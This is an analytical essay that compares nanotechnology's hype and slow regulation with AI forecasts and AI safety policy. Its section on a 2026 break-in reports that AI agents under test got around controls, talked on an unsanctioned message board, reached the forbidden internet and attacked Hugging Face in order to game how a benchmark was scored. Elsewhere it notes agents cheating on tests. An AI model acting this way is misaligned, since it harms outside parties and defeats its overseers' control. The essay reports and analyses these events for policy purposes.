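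In both fields, promoters also supplied the numbers by which others judged them. According to Klaessig, Roco told a 2019 meeting that he had persuaded five or six government agencies to make nanotechnology a top priority within five months. Roco said he offered each agency a surprise, because "[i]f it's an improvement people are not interested." Two decades after that campaign, the programme's retrospective, *NNI at 20 years*, cited an estimate of about $3 trillion in worldwide revenue by 2020. This estimate counted products for which nanotechnology is "a condition for competitiveness", whereas earlier ones had used "affected by" and then "play a key role". OpenAI likewise judged its research intern by its own definition.

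### Where they differ

The assembler failed because nobody had a crude working version to improve. Even people who take the idea seriously place it in the future, as *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research* does in its definition of advanced nanotechnology. AI developers have had working versions for years, and they sell each one to help pay for the next. Leaders of AI laboratories have missed some of their predicted dates, but AI can already finish well-specified tasks that take a person a working week. AI could still stop short of AGI, but it can no longer fail as the assembler did, with nothing built.

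Progress in AI is also easier to measure. In 2006 the National Academies could not tell how far away an assembler was, because there was hardly anything to test. Even ordinary nanoparticles were difficult to measure at first, and Harper co-founded NanoSight to sell instruments that made them visible in liquid. Anyone with access to an AI model can test it on the day of its release. However, an AI agent may try to cheat on the test, which is not a problem when measuring nanoparticles.

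The US government funded much of nanotechnology, whereas AI investment is mostly private. Harper puts US federal spending on the nanotechnology initiative since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including the amount requested for 2026. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* estimates that investment in AI is at least ten times as large. A government that pays for research can require more safety work as a condition of the grant. The US government had this power over much of nanotechnology but made little use of it, and it has much less of it over AI laboratories. Government funders could also wait decades for results. Private investors are less patient, so a rule that delays a product costs an AI company more and gives it a stronger reason to resist.

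Nanotechnology's promoters feared a backlash and wanted the public to be calm. They had some reason to be afraid, since environmental extremists carried out a bombing campaign against researchers in the field, as The Conversation recounts. Some AI leaders, such as Amodei, instead raise the alarm themselves. Audétat's account gives a reason to suspect their motives, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. But such a warning also invites rules that would bind the company, which counts against reading it as advertising. Outsiders cannot determine the motive, so evidence that does not rely on a laboratory's word is especially valuable.

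### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence of this kind comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability, and intended the agents to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. No human told them to attack, and some agents took part even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their assigned task.

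METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the right answer through cheating, but believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it. They had misunderstood the scoring, and the attack did not improve their scores.

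OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice its agents' activity. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

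In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the incident implied that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings." This goes well beyond a promise about future capabilities. The victim had found the intruder before OpenAI came forward, so one can accept that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without trusting OpenAI's forecasts.

The details are less certain than the central fact. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. But the three could not read all the material, and they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of the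 wording. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report also left gaps.

The incident also took place under unusual conditions, since the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The suggestion that it may be the last is a forecast, as is the fear that a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

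Still, near-term risks are better evidence about long-term ones in AI than they were in nanotechnology. The nanotubes in tennis rackets were not early assemblers, so a toxicologist could study them without learning anything about grey goo. Officials in 2004 could therefore safely put grey goo aside and concentrate on nanoparticles. OpenAI's agents, however, got around controls and organised themselves without permission, which is a weaker form of what people fear from later systems. Officials who study today's AI incidents are also gathering evidence about the larger danger, though not about how soon it might arrive.

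### Which lessons carry over

Nanotechnology is a better guide to how institutions behave than to what AI will do. Its voluntary schemes suggest that companies with worrying data have the least reason to share it. OpenAI deserves credit for giving METR access, but it did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. An investigator who needs the company's consent is in much the same position as the EPA was in 2008. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents and acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months.

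The contrast between the EPA and the FDA should also carry over to AI, because it depended more on the agencies' procedures than on the chemistry. The FDA already made each company prove its claim before the next stage, so it did not have to decide whether nanotechnology was revolutionary. A regulator can set up such a procedure before anyone knows which claims are true.

The assembler's failure is almost no evidence about whether AGI will fail. A failure rate cannot be estimated from one technology, and the assembler failed because nobody built a first working machine, whereas AI systems already work. However, AI's progress so far does not guarantee that the laboratories' boldest forecasts of when AGI will arrive are right.

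A government also cannot assume that delay will again do little visible harm. Many early nanomaterials were embedded in solid products, and companies introduced them over years through ordinary factories. By contrast, the agents at OpenAI that attacked Hugging Face on 11 July had started their message board three days earlier.

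## How have governments timed AI safety rules?

Some rules for AI arrived much sooner than those for nanotechnology. At a summit in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The first binding EU duties for companies that make such models took effect 21 months after that declaration, compared with a governance lag of more than eight years for nanomaterials.

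The EU could move this quickly because it was already negotiating a broad AI law. The lead time, from starting work on a rule to having it in force, was much longer. The table counts lead time from the formal proposal or bill, which leaves out any earlier consultation.

| Measure | Proposed | Takes effect | Lead time | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: first bans on harmful uses | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | In force |
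| EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | In force |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | Postponed from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems inside products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | Postponed from August 2027 |
| EU ban on AI tools for sexual deepfakes | After November 2025 | December 2026 | Under 13 months | In force |
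| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Never | None | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | About 1 year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months | Signed, not yet in force |

None of these dates comes from a forecast of AGI. Legislative calendars and the slow drafting of technical standards explain most of them.

### Europe postponed the rules it had prepared longest

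The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft had no specific duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and lawmakers added those duties during negotiations. A faster legislature would have passed a law without specific rules for some of the decade's most important AI products. The delay helped only because lawmakers could still amend the text when the technology changed.

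The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages. The largest group of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps to decide who gets a loan. Lawmakers postponed these duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In its preamble, they blamed delays in producing the technical standards for compliance and in setting up the national bodies that would supervise and certify the systems. These delays made the burden on companies heavier than lawmakers had expected.

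The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, also gave a broader motive. Its June 2026 announcement, reprinted in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, presents the change as part of a campaign to cut regulation and make European business more competitive. Neither explanation depends on when AGI might arrive. The lawmakers gave no sign that they had considered whether AGI was close enough to hurry the standards or far enough away to wait.

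The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final text drops that condition and sets fixed dates instead, as Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, told its members. Companies can now plan ahead, but the standards could be late again. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

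The same regulation bans AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers added this ban to a text that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, and the ban took effect in December 2026. They acted quickly because the harm was already widespread and had identifiable victims, and hardly anyone would defend the tools. They also did not have to wait for a detailed technical standard, since the regulation requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from companies.

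### A Commission president repeats the laboratories' dates

On 20 May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen publicly used a timeline like those of AI laboratories (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

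She was arguing for a more flexible budget, not proposing a safety rule. She complained that the EU commits 90 per cent of its money in advance and keeps less than 4 per cent for unexpected needs. She cited AI and natural disasters as examples of how the world can change during a budget cycle.

That November, 73 scientists from Europe, Britain and North America asked her to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Their letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, says the Commission disclosed after a lengthy process that its sources were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The scientists called these statements marketing, driven by profit and ideology instead of evidence.

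A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson said it meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that planners should prepare for different scenarios. This position is sensible but hard to reconcile with what von der Leyen said. The two are consistent only if "approach human reasoning" is a weaker claim than "human-level", a difference most listeners would have missed.

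The scientists were right about the sourcing, because a public body with its own scientific advisers should not have relied on three executives whose companies gain from the claim. It is less clear whether the claim was wrong. "Approaching human reasoning" is too vague to judge true or false, but AI proved important mathematical results in 2026, which fits the phrase better than many of the signatories probably expected. She did not need to give a date, since uncertainty about AI is enough to justify a flexible budget.

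The episode also suggests that such dates have the most influence on policies that promote AI. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), co-written by a signatory of the letter, points to the Commission's plan for AI investment, which predicts that the next generation of models will bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". It also criticises a strategy that tells organisations to consider AI as a possible solution in every strategic decision, and the goal of tripling data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Later the same month, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to start in 2026, the year in which its president had expected AI to approach human reasoning.

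### American states settled on disclosure

California tried a stricter law first. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that a smaller model in a sensitive setting could be more dangerous, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

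Newsom signed the milder SB 53 exactly a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it does not let officials stop a release. The duties depend on how much computing power a company used to train a model, and the heaviest duties also depend on the company's revenue. They began on 1 January 2026, the usual starting day for new Californian laws. California's lead time was 23 months if measured from the first bill instead of the second.

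New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Amodei lists among the disclosure laws that Anthropic helped to pass. None of these laws depends on agreement about when AGI will arrive, because a company can publish its safety procedures whether that happens in 2027 or 2047.

The federal government has repeatedly tried to override such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In a framework released in 2026, the White House asks Congress to override these laws and not to create a new regulatory body, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).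 The framework was still a proposal in July 2026. If Congress adopted it without passing a federal safety law to replace the state laws, the country would lose its existing disclosure rules, and the lead time for new ones would start over.

### Washington chose voluntary measures

The federal government's main step before the autumn was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It encourages developers to voluntarily give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The White House gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to act on the part of the order that deals with the most advanced models. Outsiders still could not read the resulting framework on 9 September, more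 than three months after the order, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

Officials could move much faster when they used powers they already had. The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* (2026) reports that by 17 June, US authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models because of national security concerns. An order issued about two weeks earlier had only encouraged cooperation. The intervention concerned existing models, so it did not depend on a forecast, but it applied to only one company and set no general rule for later cases.

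AI agents then carried out break-ins over the summer, including the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading companies agreed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means a company can break it without legal penalty. The text mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely.

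The companies also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This was clearly a response to the break-ins. OpenAI had admitted its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, ten weeks before the accord. Public opinion may have mattered too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken in the second-to-last week of September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development.

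Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. The accord is more specific than a general promise to be careful, since outsiders can check whether a company has brought in an auditor. But it has the same weakness as the EPA's voluntary scheme for nanomaterials, because a company with something to hide loses little by doing less than it promised. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but named no members.

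On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to write the new term into law. The US government thus named all AI after its most ambitious form while declining to regulate it. The new term also makes rules harder to write, because it covers both ordinary chatbots and systems that outperform everyone.

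### How Anthropic's request grew

Anthropic is the best case for testing whether a company's timeline drives its policy, because it has published both. In October 2024 it urged governments to act within 18 months, a period that ended in April 2026. During that time it mostly supported disclosure.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape human control, but could not tell what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Citing the Collingridge dilemma, he argues that a detailed law written then might have burdened companies with pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure was meant to produce the evidence for a more precise law later.

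This account slightly simplifies the history. In August 2024 Amodei told Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047, after amendments, probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The bill required much more than disclosure. Anthropic was cautious about early rules, but it was willing to accept one it had helped to soften.

By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to regulate. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed security experts. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a set level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a release if the results were bad enough. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft,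 and warned against going further before the evidence justified it.

Three months later he went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises the plan he published on 12 September. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The November essay turns this plan into principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without effective human control.

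*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a proposal to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government be able to block training as well as release. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose large benefits.

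This shift came from changes in the evidence of what existing models could do and in politicians' willingness to listen. A change in expected dates cannot explain it. Amodei gave earlier dates in January 2025 than in June 2026, but he asked for disclosure in 2025 and for compulsory testing in 2026. So the company most associated with early dates did not treat them as a sufficient reason for strict rules, and a government has little reason to do so either.

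The sequence also shows how quickly a rule can fall behind. SB 53 had been in force for five months when Anthropic, which had supported it, said publicly that disclosure was not enough. The law is still useful, because regulators need incident reports to write a testing rule, and companies that already document their risks will find it easier to prepare for tests. But a legislature that expected to revisit the subject in five years would have missed three changes in what Anthropic thought necessary.

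### What the other laboratories want

By mid-July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that all three wanted independent outsiders to test such models before release, and a single body to set standards and restrict access to dangerous models. All three also wanted the United States to lead, and preferred one national system to differing state laws. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency that could block a release.

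The three justified these plans with near-term dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which testers can already look for in models. OpenAI's later proposal depends more on the far future. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each one. These limits don't require predicting a date, because each would apply whenever a system reached it. But the companies would first have to agree on how to measure intelligence beyond the human level, and disputes over that could delay the rule more than disputes over dates.

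On the same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Few governments would reject that principle, but it is too broad for a regulator to use in deciding which systems a company may build.

Some people doubt that the companies mean what they propose. In September the New York legislator Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that technology companies have long told the public one thing and paid lobbyists to argue the opposite (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Another reason for some caution is that, according to The Straits Times, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, whose administration resists the kind of binding rules that OpenAI now requests. The donation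 isn't enough to establish what they wanted, and OpenAI's position has changed since. A better test would be whether the companies spend as much to pass a specific bill as they have spent on politics in general.

### Each side tells the other to act first

The administration's main objection is China. Curi and colleagues report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Less than four weeks later, he argued that the laboratories must take responsibility for the risks themselves. When an interviewer asked about executives who call for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." Stan (2026) adds in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that Bessent planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents.

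Bessent's two answers are hard to reconcile. If the United States must not slow down, it matters little whether a law or a company's own choice causes the delay. But he does identify a weakness in the laboratories' case, because a company that considers its next model dangerous can hold it back without permission. Anthropic has held back slightly, delaying the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. The laboratories answer that one company's restraint just lets its rivals overtake it, and that only a law can bind everyone.

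This is a waiting game like the one in food packaging. Nanotechnology research on packaging slowed during that deadlock, but AI companies continue to train more capable models, so the problem grows each month that a government waits.

Sacks objects to Amodei's plan on other grounds, calling it regulatory capture. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of testing, but businesses with many small custom models cannot. A threshold based on computing power, as in Anthropic's June proposal, would answer this objection by exempting most of those models. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them, so the exemption would leave part of the risk unregulated.

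On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen wrote that no new law and no real enforcement had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay. Eleven weeks is a short time for any legislature. California took almost nine months to get SB 53 from introduction to signature, even though it was a milder law and the governor had said he wanted one. The administration's open resistance is better evidence that a federal law is not close.

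Even a Congress willing to regulate AI might act too late if Amodei's timeline is right. He wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act. If a federal bill were introduced on 30 November 2026 and took as long as SB 53, it would take effect in late November 2027, midway through the period when he thinks a "country of geniuses" is likely. If it took as long as the AI Act's first bans, it would take effect at the end of August 2030.

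## Which promises can a regulator safely act on?

A law can take years to come into force, so officials often have to start work on it while the danger is still a prediction. In the 2000s, philosophers who studied nanotechnology disagreed about when a prediction justifies that effort.

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised a recurring argument in the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer starts with a possibility, such as molecular manufacturing within 20 to 50 years, then treats it as a certainty without offering new evidence, and concludes that we have a present duty, such as preparing the economy for global abundance. Nordmann's most extreme example was research on ageing. If doctors could stop people ageing, withholding the treatment might well resemble murder. This kind of argument can easily suggest that someone who doubts the research today is therefore an accomplice to murder,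 which does not follow.

He thought this habit did harm because "ethical concern is a scarce resource". Ethicists debated machines that could read thoughts and paid less attention to deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes were already changing patients' moods. He approved of some concern about the future, such as the response to global warming. People had first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and their case did not depend on a scientific breakthrough that nobody had made.

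Some of the predictions Nordmann found incredible look more reasonable now. He quoted the minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers, according to which paralysed patients could send 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020 if that rate of progress continued. Nordmann called this extrapolation a misuse of Moore's law. In 2023 two American research groups reported implants that let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly 40 to 50 per cent of normal conversational speed. The implants decoded attempts to speak rather than thoughts, so his scepticism was partly right, but the extrapolation came closer than he expected.

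Nordmann also dismissed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2006 argument that human-level AI by 2050 deserved consideration because nobody could rule it out. He was right to object to this reasoning, since nobody can rule out many things. But AI agents now finish well-specified tasks that take a person a working week, and 24 years remain until 2050. By the standard he applied to global warming, AI has become a trend that officials can check.

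### How much should an unlikely disaster count?

Defenders of speculative ethics replied that officials should consider how much is at stake as well as how likely it is. People insure their houses against fires they do not expect. In its simplest form, this reasoning says that a precaution is worth taking if

probability of the harm × size of the harm × share of it that the precaution prevents > cost of the precaution

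Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion and a safety programme would prevent a tenth of the damage. The programme is worth up to $100 million if the chance of the accident is 1 per cent, but only up to $100,000 if the chance is one in 100,000. An official who cannot tell these two probabilities apart does not know whether to fund a laboratory or a single researcher. High stakes are therefore a good reason to investigate a promise before acting on it.

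The editors of a book on nanotechnology's ethics had suggested that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that the defenders had overlooked the time that remote concerns take away from nearer ones. They also complained that hardly anyone had an incentive to check the claims made for nanotechnology or to hold the people making them to account, and they called for more discussion of the quality of promises.

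Their reply is a stronger argument against spending heavily on a remote danger than against cheap preparation. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School takes a useful middle position, arguing that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the more they should stick to theory and avoid practical recommendations. This suggests that a regulator should match the strength of a measure to how much is known. A vague prediction can justify a small study or a duty to report incidents, but detailed engineering rules require knowing what the machine will look like.

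### Feasible, usable and desirable

Nordmann and Rip wanted "reality checks" on promises. In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) agreed but thought such checks focused too narrowly on whether a technology would work. A typical promise also implies that people will use the technology as planned and that the result will be good. These three claims need separate checks because different people are able to judge them.

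One example was a chip that researchers at the University of Twente were developing to test sperm at home. It counted cells by measuring the change in electrical resistance as each one flowed past a pair of electrodes. The researchers had shown that it could tell sperm from tiny beads, but had not yet established whether it could measure how well the sperm moved, which also affects fertility. In the laboratory, they admitted that it was not accurate enough to replace the decisive tests.

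Even a chip that worked perfectly might be awkward to use. Someone would have to decide how patients obtained it, how often they repeated the test and what a gynaecologist should do with the result. People might also disagree about why the chip was desirable. The promoters offered men privacy but planned to let only the gynaecologist see the result, while some patients might prefer to read it themselves and skip the appointment.

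Lucivero and colleagues recommended visiting laboratories, where researchers discuss doubts that they leave out of press releases, and interviewing the people who would have to use the product. They found that promoters tend to speculate too much about what will work and too little about how values may change. The contraceptive pill, for instance, changed many people's views on sex as well as how they prevented pregnancy.

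AI agents illustrate why a regulator should keep the three claims apart. They do much better on METR's tests than in OpenAI's own work. An official predicting job losses needs to know about usability, because an employer will not keep an agent that fails half the time. For cyberattacks, it may be enough to know about feasibility, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts give the attacker a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

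### Four questions for a promise

The philosophical dispute and the two histories suggest four questions that an official could ask:

1. Is the claim specific and dated? The trillion-dollar forecast had a date, but its supporters could choose afterwards which products to count.
2. Can an outsider check it? If only the speaker holds the evidence, an official is relying on trust.
3. Does the speaker lose if it is false? Most promoters of nanotechnology did not, and some simply moved on to another field.
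4. Does the proposed action still make sense if the date slips? This is a question about the action, so an official can answer it without knowing whether the claim is true.

| Claim | Specific and dated? | Can an outsider check it? | Does the speaker lose if it is false? | Does the action still make sense if the date slips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology products will be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015 (2000) | Dated, but loosely defined | Only years later | Hardly | Funding research: yes. Training 2 million workers: no |
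| A molecular assembler could build almost anything (1986) | No | Not without a prototype | Reputation only | Small experiments: yes. Planning for abundance: no |
| Companies will volunteer safety data (EPA, 2008) | Yes, ideally within six months | Yes, by counting submissions | Hardly | Postponing a binding rule: no |
| Engineered nanomaterials might accumulate in the body (Rice University scientists, 2002) | Specific, and needs no date | Yes, in a laboratory | Reputation only | Safety tests: yes |
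| AGI will arrive by the end of 2026 (Elon Musk) | Dated, but loosely defined | Only with an agreed definition | Hardly | Emergency rules: no. Building the ability to test models: yes |
| Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly to computing (November 2026) | Yes | Largely, through its share filing | Yes, a great deal | Planning for more data centres: mostly |
| In 6–12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet (Anthropic's chief executive, September 2026) | Yes | Partly, with access to the models | Reputation only | Security tests and better containment: yes |
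| Anthropic will give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's (September 2026) | Mostly | Partly | Reputation only | Using their findings: yes. Postponing a law: no |

The Rice scientists' warning was the claim best supported by evidence and one of the least exciting. It named a material and an effect, and any competent toxicologist could test it. The tests would have been useful in 2002 or in 2012. Yet the EPA's reporting rule took 15 years, so a good claim does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

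An official should not simply add up the answers. The assembler scores poorly on the first three questions, but the small experiments that the National Academies recommended were still reasonable, because they were cheap and could produce evidence. The EPA's expectation that companies would volunteer data scores well on the first two, but it was still a poor reason to postpone a rule, because no rule was in place while the agency waited for the data.

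A precise date is also easy to give. Musk's forecast is more precise than the Rice warning but much less useful. Officials should value a date only if someone can check whether the event it refers to has happened.

A weakness of the test is that it favours dangers similar to those people have already seen. A sudden, unfamiliar danger might become specific and checkable only when it is too late to prevent. The last question is therefore especially important, because an official can take a cheap precaution against a poorly specified danger if the precaution would be worth having anyway.

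### What spending commitments prove

A binding contract is unusual evidence because the speaker has to pay if the promise fails. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended share filing puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, or about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The company had left the total blank in its first filing a week earlier.

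About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is in arrangements that include termination rights or depend on conditions not yet met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The remaining $682 billion or so is on firmer terms. Some of the long-term contracts make Anthropic pay for computing capacity even if it does not use it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise and can leave at any time.

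Anthropic would therefore lose a great deal if demand for AI collapsed, so its contracts are better evidence of what it believes than an interview with its chief executive would be. But they reflect its beliefs about demand, and are very weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. About half of the spending falls due by 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The contracts could pay off if AI became a very popular office tool, even if it never matched people at most cognitive work.

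Companies can also lose a lot of money on predictions they sincerely believe. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers then needed, and several went bankrupt. The internet did grow enormously afterwards, as they had expected, but they misjudged the timing, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

The commitments also give Anthropic a reason not to slow down. It owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. To pay that, it needs customers to keep buying and investors to stay hopeful. The contracts therefore make its promises of restraint less believable, even though they make its forecast of demand more believable.

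An official can reasonably use the filing to plan for more data centres, more electricity use and more models to inspect, but it would be a mistake to use it to choose the year an AGI law takes effect.

### Promises that stall action

A promise with an undefined goal does harm by giving everyone a reason to wait, because nobody can say when the time to act has come. Food packaging companies waited partly because nobody could tell them what nanotechnology was supposed to deliver. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed American framework, argues that whether such rules can be enforced depends on defining their terms. Officials can act without settling what AGI means. They can ask whoever makes the promise to name a task, as OpenAI partly did with its research intern, and write the rule around that task.

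A company's promise to restrain itself can also stall a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of Amodei's proposed "speed limit" internally, less than a quarter of the 60 days that is the shortest delay he has suggested for legislation. That may be about as far as a company will go alone while its rivals are racing. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Some of its restraint is visible, since VandeHei and Allen report that it recently pushed back its release schedule for its most advanced models. But Anthropic can change its mind at any time, and its restraint binds no one else. Officials can welcome it and draft a law at the same time, which the EPA failed to do with nanomaterials.

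Promised science is harder to judge, because sometimes the science is missing. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would license private organisations to verify the safety of the most powerful models. It argues that Congress should not simply pay CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet". The lack of tests is a good reason to fund research on them, but using it to postpone any duty is circular, because companies have little reason to pay for tests that no law requires. The bill partly avoids this problem by making verification compulsory while the tests are still being developed. The verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year, and an attorney general could ask a court to block a dangerous product.

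Amodei argues for slowing down on the promise of scientific progress. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to learn from, and compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models cheat and deceive in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is more specific than a general call for research, but an official who wanted to rely on it should still ask which results should exist by then and what the company would do if they did not.

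Promoters sometimes object that any rule would delay a technology's benefits and people would die as a result. The American official who told insurers in 2004 that halting nanotechnology would be unethical was making this argument. It is a serious argument. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, people would die during a long delay from diseases that AI could have cured.

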